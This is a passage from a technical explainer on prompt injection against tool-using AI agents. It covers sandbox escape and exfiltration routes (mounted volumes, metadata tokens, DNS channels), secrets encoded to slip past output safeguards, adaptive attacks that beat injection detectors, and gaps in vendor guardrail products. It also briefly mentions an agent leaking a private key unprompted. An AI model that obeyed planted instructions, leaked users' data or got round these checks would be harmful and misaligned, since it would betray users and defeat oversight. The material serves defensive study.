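The usual remedy is to let the model write any program but run it only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Not every developer does this. According to AppSec Adventures' *Hardening LLM-based Applications* (2025), NVIDIA's red team still listed unsandboxed execution of model-written code among three major risks in 2025. The large hosted products do use sandboxes, and Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes two designs in ChatGPT.

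A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, users and network connections but shares the core of the host's operating system. ChatGPT's data-analysis tool starts one when it needs to run code or store an uploaded file. The container can run several programs at once. Inside it, a small web server receives files and code from ChatGPT's main servers, passes the code to a Python process and sends back the output. The web server can also fail. In June 2024, Park uploaded a spreadsheet with a hyperlink that caused an error the server didn't handle properly, and the flaw remained open until December.

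WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that a browser runs in a small virtual environment. Each program gets its own memory and can use only the functions that the surrounding software supplies. ChatGPT's Canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, runs code this way. The design restricts access to the computer's files, and the program usually has no cloud account to use. It can reach the network only if the developer has supplied a function for it.

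Both designs try to prevent a program from escaping to the machine underneath. An injected program may not need to escape, because developers put useful things inside:

| Within reach | Why it is there | What an injected program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files and earlier results | The user wants an analysis of them | Read, alter or delete them |
| A folder shared with the host | The agent and the interpreter exchange files | Read anything else in the folder |
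| Cloud credentials | The code needs stored data | Use every right that comes with them |
| Network routes | The code downloads data or software | Send data out and receive commands |
| Printed output | The model needs the result | Put private data or new instructions into the context |

The shared folder, the credentials and most of the network routes are more typical of containers on a server. Both designs still have uploaded data and printed output, because an interpreter needs input and output to be useful.

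### Unit 42's investment assistant

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a container setup in 2025 using an investment assistant that it built twice, with the open-source agent frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen. One agent handled the conversation and passed work to two others. The news agent could search and read the web. The stock agent could query a database of portfolios, look up share prices and draw charts with a code interpreter, which ran in a Docker container.

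The first of the two interpreter attacks targeted a mounted volume, a folder on the host that also appears inside the container. Developers often set one up so that the agent and the interpreter can exchange files, and they may mistakenly mount a folder that contains credentials. A request to the assistant made the interpreter search the folder for secrets and return them encoded, to get around the safeguards most leading models have against printing credentials openly. The container worked as it should, but it had no boundary between the files needed for charts and everything else in the folder.

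In the other attack, the code contacted the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a virtual machine can look up information about itself. That information includes an access token for the machine's service account. An attacker with the token can impersonate the agent or its tools to other cloud services. The missing boundary here was a network rule blocking internal addresses.

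The attacker in both tests was a user of the assistant, so neither shows tool-chain injection. In Unit 42's one attack through a web page, the planted text made the assistant use its web reader to leak the conversation, and the interpreter wasn't involved. The tests are good evidence of what model-written code can reach in a carelessly configured container, but they don't measure how often a web page could get the model to write such code.

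Unit 42 attributed the results to configuration and design and said that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen was inherently vulnerable, so neither framework had anything to patch. It advised developers to mount only specific folders, allow outbound connections only to necessary domains, block internal addresses, remove unneeded system privileges, and cap memory and processing time. It also warned that the default settings of container sandboxes are often insufficient.

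### Network leaks from hosted interpreters

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a hosted interpreter called AgentCore Code Interpreter. It runs code in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates programs more strongly than a container does. Customers choose between a public mode, a private-network mode and a "Sandbox" mode, which AWS originally advertised as offering complete isolation with no external access. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that programs in Sandbox mode could still make DNS queries.

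DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A query for a name eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner. A program can therefore send data out by putting it in the names it looks up, and the owner can send data back in the answers. BeyondTrust used this method to control a supposedly isolated interpreter from outside and to copy test files from Amazon's storage service.

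The interpreter could read those files because it ran under a cloud role, a set of permissions attached to the service. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit gave it read access to all of an account's stored files, full access to one type of database and access to every secret in the account's secrets manager. The attack didn't require breaking out of the microVM, whose isolation BeyondTrust praised.

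As the attacker's entry point, BeyondTrust prepared a spreadsheet file containing text that would influence the Python an agent wrote if the file's contents became part of the prompt. But much of the work involved running code in the interpreter to see what got out. Like Unit 42's tests, it provides much stronger evidence of the leak than of how likely an agent is to trigger it.

AWS took more than seven months to close the route. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had rolled it back by 17 November, and in December it decided to change its documentation instead. It said the mode needed DNS so that code could reach the storage service, which had been a key customer requirement. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the technique on 15 April.

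ChatGPT had a similar leak. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from the code runtime to the public internet that could carry a user's messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge or approval. The same path could give an attacker remote access to the runtime. According to The Hacker News (2026), the channel was again DNS. ChatGPT's guardrails against unauthorised sharing and direct network requests didn't cover it.

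Check Point's attack began with a malicious prompt in the conversation, or with a custom version of ChatGPT that its builder had rigged. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself.

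### "The code runs in a sandbox, so the injection is harmless"

This argument is common and partly right. Its conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. Everything the injected text causes happens inside the sandbox.
2. The sandbox contains nothing worth stealing or damaging.
3. Nothing private can leave it.
4. The result it returns can do no harm.

The first premise often fails because a sandbox usually surrounds only one of an agent's several tools, as in Codex. In the buyer's case, even if supplier C's program had run in an excellent sandbox, the assistant would still have sent the email from outside it. A coding agent's shell may have no sandbox at all when it runs on a programmer's own machine.

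Whether the sandbox is empty depends on its use, and a sandbox for data analysis generally has to contain the user's data. A developer can keep it closer to empty by starting a fresh sandbox for each call and copying in only the inputs that the calculation needs. Calculating the buyer's totals, for example, requires a few prices and a quantity, but not the budget or the contract. This is less convenient, because the next calculation can't pick up where the last one stopped.

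The third premise failed in the AWS and ChatGPT leaks, even though the makers of both products had tried to restrict outside connections. DNS is easy to miss because many programs need it to work. Even closing the network completely isn't enough, because the interpreter's printed output goes back into the agent's context, and another tool can send it out from there. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the whole agent, however well its developer has sealed the interpreter.

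The strongest form of the sandbox starts empty for each call, receives only the prices and the quantity, holds no credentials, has no network connection and returns a few numbers. Supplier C cannot use it to steal the budget or damage the buyer's files, so the argument holds for theft and damage through the interpreter. Many agents would be much safer if their interpreters worked this way.

### A false result from a sealed sandbox

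The fourth premise still fails, because a sandbox limits what a program can access but doesn't check whether its answer is right. Suppose supplier A charges £120 a chair plus £150 for delivery, and supplier C charges £128 a chair with free delivery. For forty chairs, A costs £4,950 and C costs £5,120. Supplier C plants an instruction to add a 5% "handling adjustment" to competitors' chair prices when comparing totals. If the model follows it, the program calculates A's total as £5,190. C then appears £70 cheaper to the buyer, although it is actually £170 more expensive.

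The program ran correctly on the suppliers' real prices, without leaking a file or breaking a sandbox rule. An arithmetic parser would have given the same wrong answer, since `(40 * 120 * 1.05) + 150` is valid arithmetic, but the buyer could spot the stray 1.05 in a single line. A long statistical program has many more places to hide a change.

Planted text can make a model give a false answer without running any code. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, for example, a planted database record makes a model misname someone's favourite book. Running code may make a false answer more convincing, because people have good reason to trust a computed total more than a model's guess.

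A false result can also be a file. Park showed that a prompt could start a background process in ChatGPT's container that watched for documents from the user and replaced their hyperlinks with links the attacker chose. The process needed no network connection because the user would download the altered documents and perhaps share them with colleagues. The container reset at the end of each session, but sessions could last for hours. A fresh sandbox for each call would stop the process from waiting for later documents, but code could still alter a document provided for that call.

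For a short calculation, the buyer or the harness can repeat it from the quoted prices, using a program that has never received text from the suppliers' pages. This check catches the 5% adjustment. Tampering is much harder to catch in work such as cleaning a large dataset or choosing a statistical model, where two legitimate programs could reasonably give different answers and a small malicious change would look like an ordinary difference between them.

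## Why screening retrieved text does not secure later tool calls

A developer could try to protect the buyer's assistant with a retrieval check, a guardrail that inspects retrieved content before the model reads it and then passes, cleans or blocks it. If the check removes the planted paragraph from supplier C's page at step 3, that paragraph can't lead the model to run the program at step 4 or send the email at step 5. One check would then cover every tool the assistant has, including any the developer adds later.

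A developer who leaves the later calls unchecked for this reason is assuming four things:

1. All hostile text enters through retrieval.
2. The check recognises it.
3. The danger is visible in the text alone.
4. Text that passes can lead only to acceptable actions.

### Hostile text that doesn't come from a search

A check attached to search doesn't cover the output of the assistant's code interpreter, which also goes into the context. A program that prints the current supplier's contract outputs whatever that supplier wrote in it. A program that fails can also bring text in. For example, if Python can't convert a spreadsheet cell to a number because it contains words, the error message quotes those words, and the harness passes the message to the model.

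*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user wants a chemistry tutoring session and the booking tool's result contains planted text. The model then records blood pressure readings with an unrelated health-tracking tool. Planted text can also reach the model through memory, as in an attack by Greshake and colleagues that survived a reset.

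*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats all tool results, files, email, saved memory and output from other agents as untrusted. It treats the user's own messages as trusted but notes that even this can be a mistake, since someone can trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text.

The defender's best response is to screen everything that enters the context, which a developer can do at the point where the harness adds tool results. This closes most of the gap, but the check has to run again whenever text changes form. The hidden text in TrendAI's passport test was part of an image until software converted it to words. The check will also have to process far more harmless text that looks like commands, such as build logs, setup instructions and error messages that recommend installing a missing package,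 so it has to be good at telling harmless instructions from hostile ones.

### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks, which the tester designs to beat a particular defence, test a detector better than a fixed list of known attacks. A fixed list is the simplest test, but a real attacker whose text fails can write a new one.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions. Half were meant to harm the user directly, for example by moving money, and half to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

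Three of the eight defences were retrieval checks. The first, Protect AI's injection classifier, flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. The second asked a language model whether a text contained an attack, yes or no. Its detection rate on the Vicuna agent fell from 34% to zero once the attacks were adapted. The third tried to catch gibberish by filtering out text with a low probability under a language model. It caught 65% of the machine-made attack strings that were not designed to evade it, but only 1% of those that were.

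The other five defences changed the prompt or retrained the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences, even though only 9% of the original attacks had worked on the Llama agent with no defence. But Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the agent's model and the detector. They also tested each defence on its own, and both models were small even for the time.

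*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defences were separate text filters. An automated search that received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 people, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

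Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *AutoDojo* with a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether its planted text had worked. The attacker had six rounds to improve the text, and the same text had to work on agents serving different user requests. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, while the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean retrieved text, the success rate rose from 12.6% with the fixed attack to 33.4% with the adaptive one.

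All three studies tested a Protect AI detector, with very different results:

| Study | What the attacker had | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Full access to the agent's model and the detector | Above 50% |
| Nasr and colleagues | The detector's verdict and score after each try | Above 90% |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the attack had worked | 15.4% |

The agents and test cases also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. But it does show that no single one of these figures measures the detector's strength. An outsider could carry out the weakest of these attacks, because someone who redirects a payment to their own account can see when the money arrives. An attacker could also plausibly see the detector's score, since anyone can download Protect AI's model and practise on it.

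A defender can reasonably argue that the filter doesn't have to be perfect, because the model behind it has become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. With no failures in 129, the true share of similar scenarios where an attack succeeds could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A resistant model can also make a weak filter look good. Ma and colleagues' fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter in front of that model would score well.

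Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and attacks from it now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then had AI agents search for new attacks. With Google's outside defences switched off, the agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. Those agents also ran on Argon. When the agents ran on the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, their attacks on Argon failed in nearly every scenario. A model that resists current attacks may therefore be vulnerable to attacks found by more capable models.

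Kurakin and colleagues left the external defences on in one smaller test. Their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared with 2 for an older public attack tool.

### A hundred attempts on a 99% filter

A filter that catches 99% of attacks sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

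*P*(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A filter that catches 99.9% of attempts lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it rises to about 63%.

An injected text that passes the filter succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and has a suitable tool. If one in twenty of the texts that pass leads to the attacker's action, *p* falls to 0.0005, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 5%. A weak filter can therefore give more protection than the first calculation suggests if the model behind it rarely follows injected instructions.

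The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If supplier C sends the same paragraph a hundred times, a filter that always classifies the same text the same way will catch all the copies or none, so the chance stays at 1%. Later attempts also add little when some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, because early attempts succeed on the easy ones. The defender may also notice the failed attempts and block the sender.

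Published figures for Claude models fit this pattern. They measure attacks on the models, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
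|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are all lower than they would be if each attempt were independent, and the gap is widest at 100 attempts. Developers can't assume other models do as well as Opus 5. According to Schneier on Security, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on the same test was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

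Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each failure. Each new attempt is then more likely to succeed, so the cumulative success rate rises faster than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues' agents shared notes as they worked, and they broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. At a constant success rate per query, they would have broken about 26% by 320 queries, the maximum allowed, but they broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios in the test, that is a difference of about eight. Still, it suggests that defenders shouldn't count on later attempts being less dangerous than earlier ones.

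### The same sentence under two requests

Many of the texts that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests weren't obviously harmful and showed no clear intent to override the user. Some presented the attacker's action as something the user's task required. A detector could catch such texts only by also flagging a lot of ordinary writing.

Suppose supplier C asks customers on its web page to copy its quotes desk on all correspondence. One buyer has asked the assistant to email a price comparison to a colleague. Following the supplier's instruction would leak that private comparison to one of the bidders. Another buyer has asked the assistant to write to supplier C and place an order in the way the page describes, where copying the quotes desk is a normal part of ordering. A check that receives only the page must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong for one of the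 buyers. Better training can't fix this, because the page doesn't contain the buyer's request.

Giving the check the user's request as well would separate these two buyers. This helps less when the request is vague or when a later message triggers the attack. In Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini, the document arrived before the user typed the reply that set off the attack.

A stricter developer could remove every instruction from retrieved text. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, treat any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. They accept that some tasks require following such instructions, such as completing the to-do items in an email, but argue that the user should then have to mark the email as trusted. They also object to detectors that flag any text resembling an instruction, such as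 a professor's directions for submitting homework, even when the model would not have acted on it.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector removed content that the agents needed. With no attack present, this reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a nuisance when most text is harmless. If an agent reads 1,000 pages, one of which contains an attack, and the check wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the user gets about ten false alarms for that one attack. Making the check more sensitive would usually produce more false alarms.

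### Steps that nobody named

A user asks an assistant, "Am I free next Friday afternoon?" The assistant calls a clock tool to get today's date, works out the date of next Friday, and looks that date up in the calendar. The user never mentioned the clock, but checking it is a harmless sub-task that the question implies. If a check blocked every call the user hadn't named, it would block the clock call, and the assistant would have to guess the date.

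Agents constantly make tool calls that the user did not ask for. An agent fixing a bug, for example, has to find the relevant files. The user asked for neither supplier C's planted "verification" nor the legitimate date lookup, so the lack of a request can't by itself mark a call as hostile.

The two calls differ in other ways. The date lookup changes nothing, needs no private data, and returns a result that the assistant uses only for the calendar query. The user's question is enough to explain it. Supplier C's program opens two files that the comparison doesn't need, and the only reason for opening them comes from supplier C's page.

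An investigator could delete the retrieved text and see whether the agent still makes the call. This test would clear the date lookup and flag supplier C's program, but it would also flag the legitimate tax calculation that supplier B's page prompted. It shows whether retrieved text caused a call, but somebody still has to judge whether the call serves the user.

Letting through every call that only reads something isn't safe either, as the 2023 email theft through ChatGPT's page-fetching plugin showed.

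Attacks succeed more often when users leave more for the agent to infer. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work such as banking and travel booking, by how much they leave unspecified. Some requests specify the action and every detail, such as a request to change an address that includes the new one. Some specify the action but leave details to a file, such as a request to pay the bill in a named document. Others leave the action itself to outside text, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

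Adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard in place succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user's request gave every detail, but in 54.2% when it left the action open. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, the attacker can write the planted action as another item, and a filter looking for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was a stronger attacker than the other models partly because it was better at making the planted call look necessary to the user's task.

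### What each kind of check can see

An execution check inspects a proposed tool call before it runs. It works later than a retrieval check and can have much more information:

| Information | Retrieval check | Execution check |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved text | Yes | If the harness supplies the history |
| The user's request | If the harness supplies it | If the harness supplies it |
| The tool the model has chosen | No, the model hasn't chosen yet | Yes |
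| The arguments | No | Yes |
| The provenance of the arguments | No | If the harness records or infers it |
| Messages the user sends after the retrieval | No | Those sent before the call |

At step 3 of the buyer's case, a retrieval check would have examined a price page containing a request to verify some totals. At step 5, an execution check could have examined a request to compare quotes, a call to the mail sender, an address from supplier C's page, and a message body made from the buyer's private files. Together, these make the theft fairly plain. An execution check can also use the model's reasoning. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines that reasoning with the user's prompt, the call and earlier tool results to infer what each call depends on.

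Retrieved text that passes screening can still lead an agent to take unacceptable actions, even when the text contains no attack. Adam and colleagues' agent published a private key without being attacked, so no retrieval check that looks for attacks would have stopped it.

Several acceptable steps can also combine to cause harm. Kurakin and colleagues cite the example of listing a folder's files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to ransomware. An execution check that judges each call separately could miss this too, so it needs a record of the earlier calls.

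A developer can respond by giving the agent very little power. If the assistant has only a search tool that can't send private data out and a calculator with its own arithmetic parser, hostile text can at most spoil the answer. The assumption that screening secures later tool calls then nearly holds, but only because the tools are limited. The assistant couldn't email the contract even if the developer removed the retrieval check.

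An execution check can fail as well, especially when it has to judge a program for the code interpreter. If the check is a language model that reads the planted text, the text may fool it too. Narisetty and colleagues therefore favour fixed rules outside the model. They tested one such system, Progent, on a small open model, where it cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. A single handwritten attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how Progent would fare against a persistent attacker.

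### What retrieval checks are still good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and block some simple or opportunistic attacks. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its browser agent. They scan for commands planted in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and adjust the model's behaviour when they find one.

Added safeguards can make a single attack attempt much less likely to succeed, but they seem to help less against repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced attack success from 7.03% to 2.09% in a coding test of Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, it reports a success rate within 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures are only a rough guide to what a retrieval check adds, because the two tests used different models and settings, and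 the safeguards may include more than text classifiers.

A retrieval check can also stop attacks that an execution check is unlikely to catch. Kang and colleagues point out that rules about an agent's actions do little against false information or a phishing link in an email summary. The agent writes the summary it was supposed to write and makes no suspicious call. Supplier C's 5% "handling adjustment" is similar, because the calculator receives a valid sum. Screening the page at least gives the developer a chance to remove the false instruction before it affects the total.

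The harness can also use a warning from the retrieval check later in the session. If the check flags supplier C's paragraph as suspicious, but without enough confidence to block the page, the harness can let the assistant read the prices but require the buyer's approval before it sends any email.

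## Which stages current guardrail products check

A developer can use a guardrail product for the buyer's assistant instead of writing every check from scratch. The products differ in when they run checks and which tools they cover, and some don't check the code interpreter at all. Vendors change them often, so a gap that existed in spring 2026 may have closed by autumn.

### NVIDIA's five kinds of check

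NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts the checks in the company's NeMo Guardrails library by when they run. As of June 2026 there are five kinds, which NVIDIA calls rails:

- Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it.
- Retrieval rails check documents that the application has looked up, and can filter out some of them.
- Dialog rails keep a conversation of several turns on a permitted course.
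- Execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results.
- Output rails check the model's answer before it reaches the user.

NVIDIA places the retrieval stage in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline, where the application looks up passages and adds them to the prompt. Supplier C's page is instead the result of a search tool that the model called, so it seems to fall under execution rails on NVIDIA's definitions. A developer could turn on retrieval rails, assume that they cover web pages, and leave the assistant's search results unchecked.

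A defence against tool-chain injection therefore needs execution rails that check both tool calls and their results.

### OpenAI's first and last agents

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software kit for building agents, including chains of agents that pass work to one another. It has input, output and tool guardrails. According to OpenAI's guide *Guardrails and human review* (as of autumn 2026), input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output.

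Suppose the developer splits the buyer's assistant into three agents. A receptionist takes the request, a researcher looks up prices and runs code, and a writer produces the comparison. Each one passes the conversation to the next through a handoff. The developer attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to every agent. Of these six guardrails, only the receptionist's input guardrail and the writer's output guardrail run. The researcher's guardrails do not run, although the researcher is the only agent that reads strangers' web pages and runs code.

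OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the March 2026 guide for JavaScript developers, explains that input guardrails are meant for user input. Its example is a customer support agent that customers might use for their maths homework. A fast, cheap model checks for homework questions and stops the run before the expensive model does much work. Checking only the first agent makes sense for that purpose, but it does not catch third-party text that arrives later in the run.

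The March sample code also had its test backwards. It flagged messages that were *not* homework, so it would have blocked ordinary customers and let homework through. OpenAI's autumn guide has the correct test. Developers who copied the earlier version would have found the mistake quickly by trying one harmless message and one forbidden one.

### Tools outside OpenAI's pipeline

Tool guardrails would protect the researcher. A developer attaches them to a tool, and they run on each call to it, wherever the agent sits in the chain. Before the tool runs, a guardrail can allow the call, reject it with a message, or stop the whole run. Afterwards, it can allow or reject the result in the same way, or stop the run.

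Tool guardrails in OpenAI's SDK work only on function tools, which developers make by wrapping functions from their own programs. They don't cover hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

The code interpreter is one of the excluded tools. An April 2026 copy of OpenAI's Python guide, *Guardrails*, lists it by name, along with web search, file search, hosted MCP servers and image generation. Two of OpenAI's own pages together imply the same. *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of its JavaScript guide, excluded hosted tools in May 2026, and *工具*, the Chinese edition of its Python tools guide, classed the code interpreter as a hosted tool in June. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, still found hosted tools outside the pipeline when it reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September.

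If the buyer's assistant used OpenAI's hosted search and interpreter, no tool guardrail would check supplier C's page or the program that opened the buyer's files.

The gap may exist because a hosted tool runs alongside the model on OpenAI's servers, so the developer's harness doesn't execute the call and may have no chance to stop it first. But that can't explain why the computer and patch tools are also excluded, since they always run in the developer's environment. The developer has to supply the code that carries out each of those tools' actions, and can put a check inside it. A developer who wants to check every program could also write a function tool that runs Python, but would have to provide and maintain the sandbox.

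Handoffs also bypass tool guardrails. When a manager agent calls another agent as a tool, that call effectively bypasses them too, because as of May OpenAI offered no direct way to attach a guardrail to it. Function tools inside the second agent can still have their own guardrails.

Human approval covers some of what the guardrails leave out. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run then pauses before the call until somebody accepts or rejects it. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI says this also works after a handoff or inside a nested agent. But in June, OpenAI told developers not to set the approval option on a shell running in its hosted containers. They could instead turn off the container's network access or restrict it to listed domains.

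Even where a tool guardrail runs, the developer has to decide what it tests. OpenAI's sample rejects any call whose arguments contain "sk-", which begins some secret keys. That test would also reject an email containing "risk-free" and allow one containing the buyer's entire budget. The sample is only meant to show where a check goes. A useful check on the buyer's mail sender would have to compare the recipient and message with what the buyer asked for.

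OpenAI's autumn guide describes a fuller check for authorised security testing. Before each sensitive call, the harness compares the target, action, arguments and caller's identity with the approved scope of work, and it refuses the call if the review times out. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer for Codex, but applications built with the SDK don't inherit it, so their developers have to add their own.

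### A check that finishes too late

Input guardrails in the Agents SDK can run in blocking or parallel mode. In blocking mode, the agent waits for the check to finish. In parallel mode, the agent and the check start at the same time, and the SDK stops the agent if the check finds a problem. Parallel was the default in OpenAI's guides from March to May 2026.

Parallel mode saves time. If the check takes *g* seconds and the agent takes *a* seconds, the user waits:

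- *g* + *a* seconds in blocking mode
- max(*g*, *a*) seconds in parallel mode

If the check takes two seconds and the task takes ten, running them in sequence takes twelve seconds and running them in parallel takes ten. In parallel mode, if the agent makes its first tool call after one and a half seconds, that call starts half a second before the check finishes. Any call that starts before the check finishes can take effect, and stopping the agent afterwards won't undo an email it has already sent. OpenAI warns that tools may already have run by the time the guardrail triggers.

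The input guardrail would approve supplier C's attack in either mode, because it receives only the buyer's request, which is innocent. The mode matters when the hostile text is in the request itself, for example when the buyer has pasted in an email from supplier C. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and its autumn sample code uses it. Parallel mode is usually a reasonable choice for an agent that can only look up public information.

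### Microsoft Foundry's four points

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, each guardrail is made up of controls. A control specifies a risk to look for, where to look for it, and what to do if it is found. The four possible "intervention points" are the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. The two tool points apply only to agents, and both they and agent guardrails as a whole are in preview, or released for trial use.

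In principle, this covers both halves of a tool-chain injection. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation gives an example control for each point. The one for tool responses scans everything a tool returns for indirect prompt injection and stops the agent before it can save the text. This is the check supplier C's page calls for. The example for tool calls is much less relevant because it looks for hate speech in the content sent to the tool.

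Microsoft says scanning adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per point. The buyer's task has fourteen points, two for each of its six tool calls plus the input and the final output. Scanning all of them would add 0.7 to 1.4 seconds, which most buyers would accept for this kind of task.

The larger limitation is that scanning works only on tools that support it. The April list names eight. Five mainly fetch information: two Bing search tools, Azure AI Search, Fabric Data Agent and SharePoint Grounding. The other three (Browser Automation, OpenAPI and Azure Functions) can fetch or act. The code interpreter and MCP tools are not on the list. A developer can still add controls to an agent that uses them, but the controls have no effect on those tools.

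A developer can also lose coverage by assigning a guardrail. An agent without one of its own inherits the guardrail of its underlying model. Once it has its own, that guardrail replaces the model's completely, and Foundry doesn't combine the two. Microsoft's example concerns violent content:

| | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What applies to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Low |
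| Tool call | None | None | No scan |
| Tool response | None | None | No scan |
| Final output | High | Low | Low |

Microsoft defines the Low setting as flagging content of low severity and above, and High as flagging only the most severe content, so Low should block more. But the same table of definitions describes Low as "least restrictive" and High as "most restrictive". A developer who relied on those descriptions could choose the opposite of what they wanted.

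Some controls work for models but not for agents. One is Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks untrusted text so a model can tell it apart from its instructions. Spotlighting can protect a model when it is part of the model's guardrail, but it has no effect when a developer assigns the same guardrail to an agent. Microsoft's guardrails currently don't apply to agents built outside the Foundry Agent Service, even if those agents appear in Foundry's control plane.

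### AWS's checkpoints and its sample code

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's product, checks the prompt before each call to a model and the response after it. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, an undated post on its security blog, describes four exposures that remain when an agent has only these checks:

1. Nothing checks a tool call's arguments between the model's decision and the tool's execution.
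2. Text from outside can influence the agent before a guardrail has evaluated it.
3. The agent may treat misleading content as authoritative and give skewed advice, for instance about a loan.
4. One agent can pass bad data to the next.

At the second exposure, the tool's result becomes part of the next prompt, and AWS says its guardrail checks every prompt before the model runs. But developers can mark which portions of a prompt the guardrail evaluates, so whether it catches supplier C's paragraph depends on those markings as well as on the detector.

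AWS's remedy is to run checks at three points: before the agent starts work on a request, before each tool call and after each tool call. Strands, AWS's open-source kit for building agents, lets developers attach their own functions at these points, and the post includes sample code for all three. The checks are in the right places, but the sample code checks less than it could there.

According to the post, the first checkpoint covers user input, other agents, MCP servers and document pipelines, but the code examines only the text of the latest user message.

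At the second stage, the code sends each of the call's arguments to the guardrail separately, but only if the argument is a string. It skips lists and other structures. If the buyer's mail sender took its recipients as a list, the quotes desk's address would go through unchecked. The guardrail checks each string it receives against content policies, such as filters for personal information, harmful material or forbidden topics. It doesn't receive the buyer's request or the call's other arguments alongside that string, so it can't judge whether comparing quotes requires sending an email.

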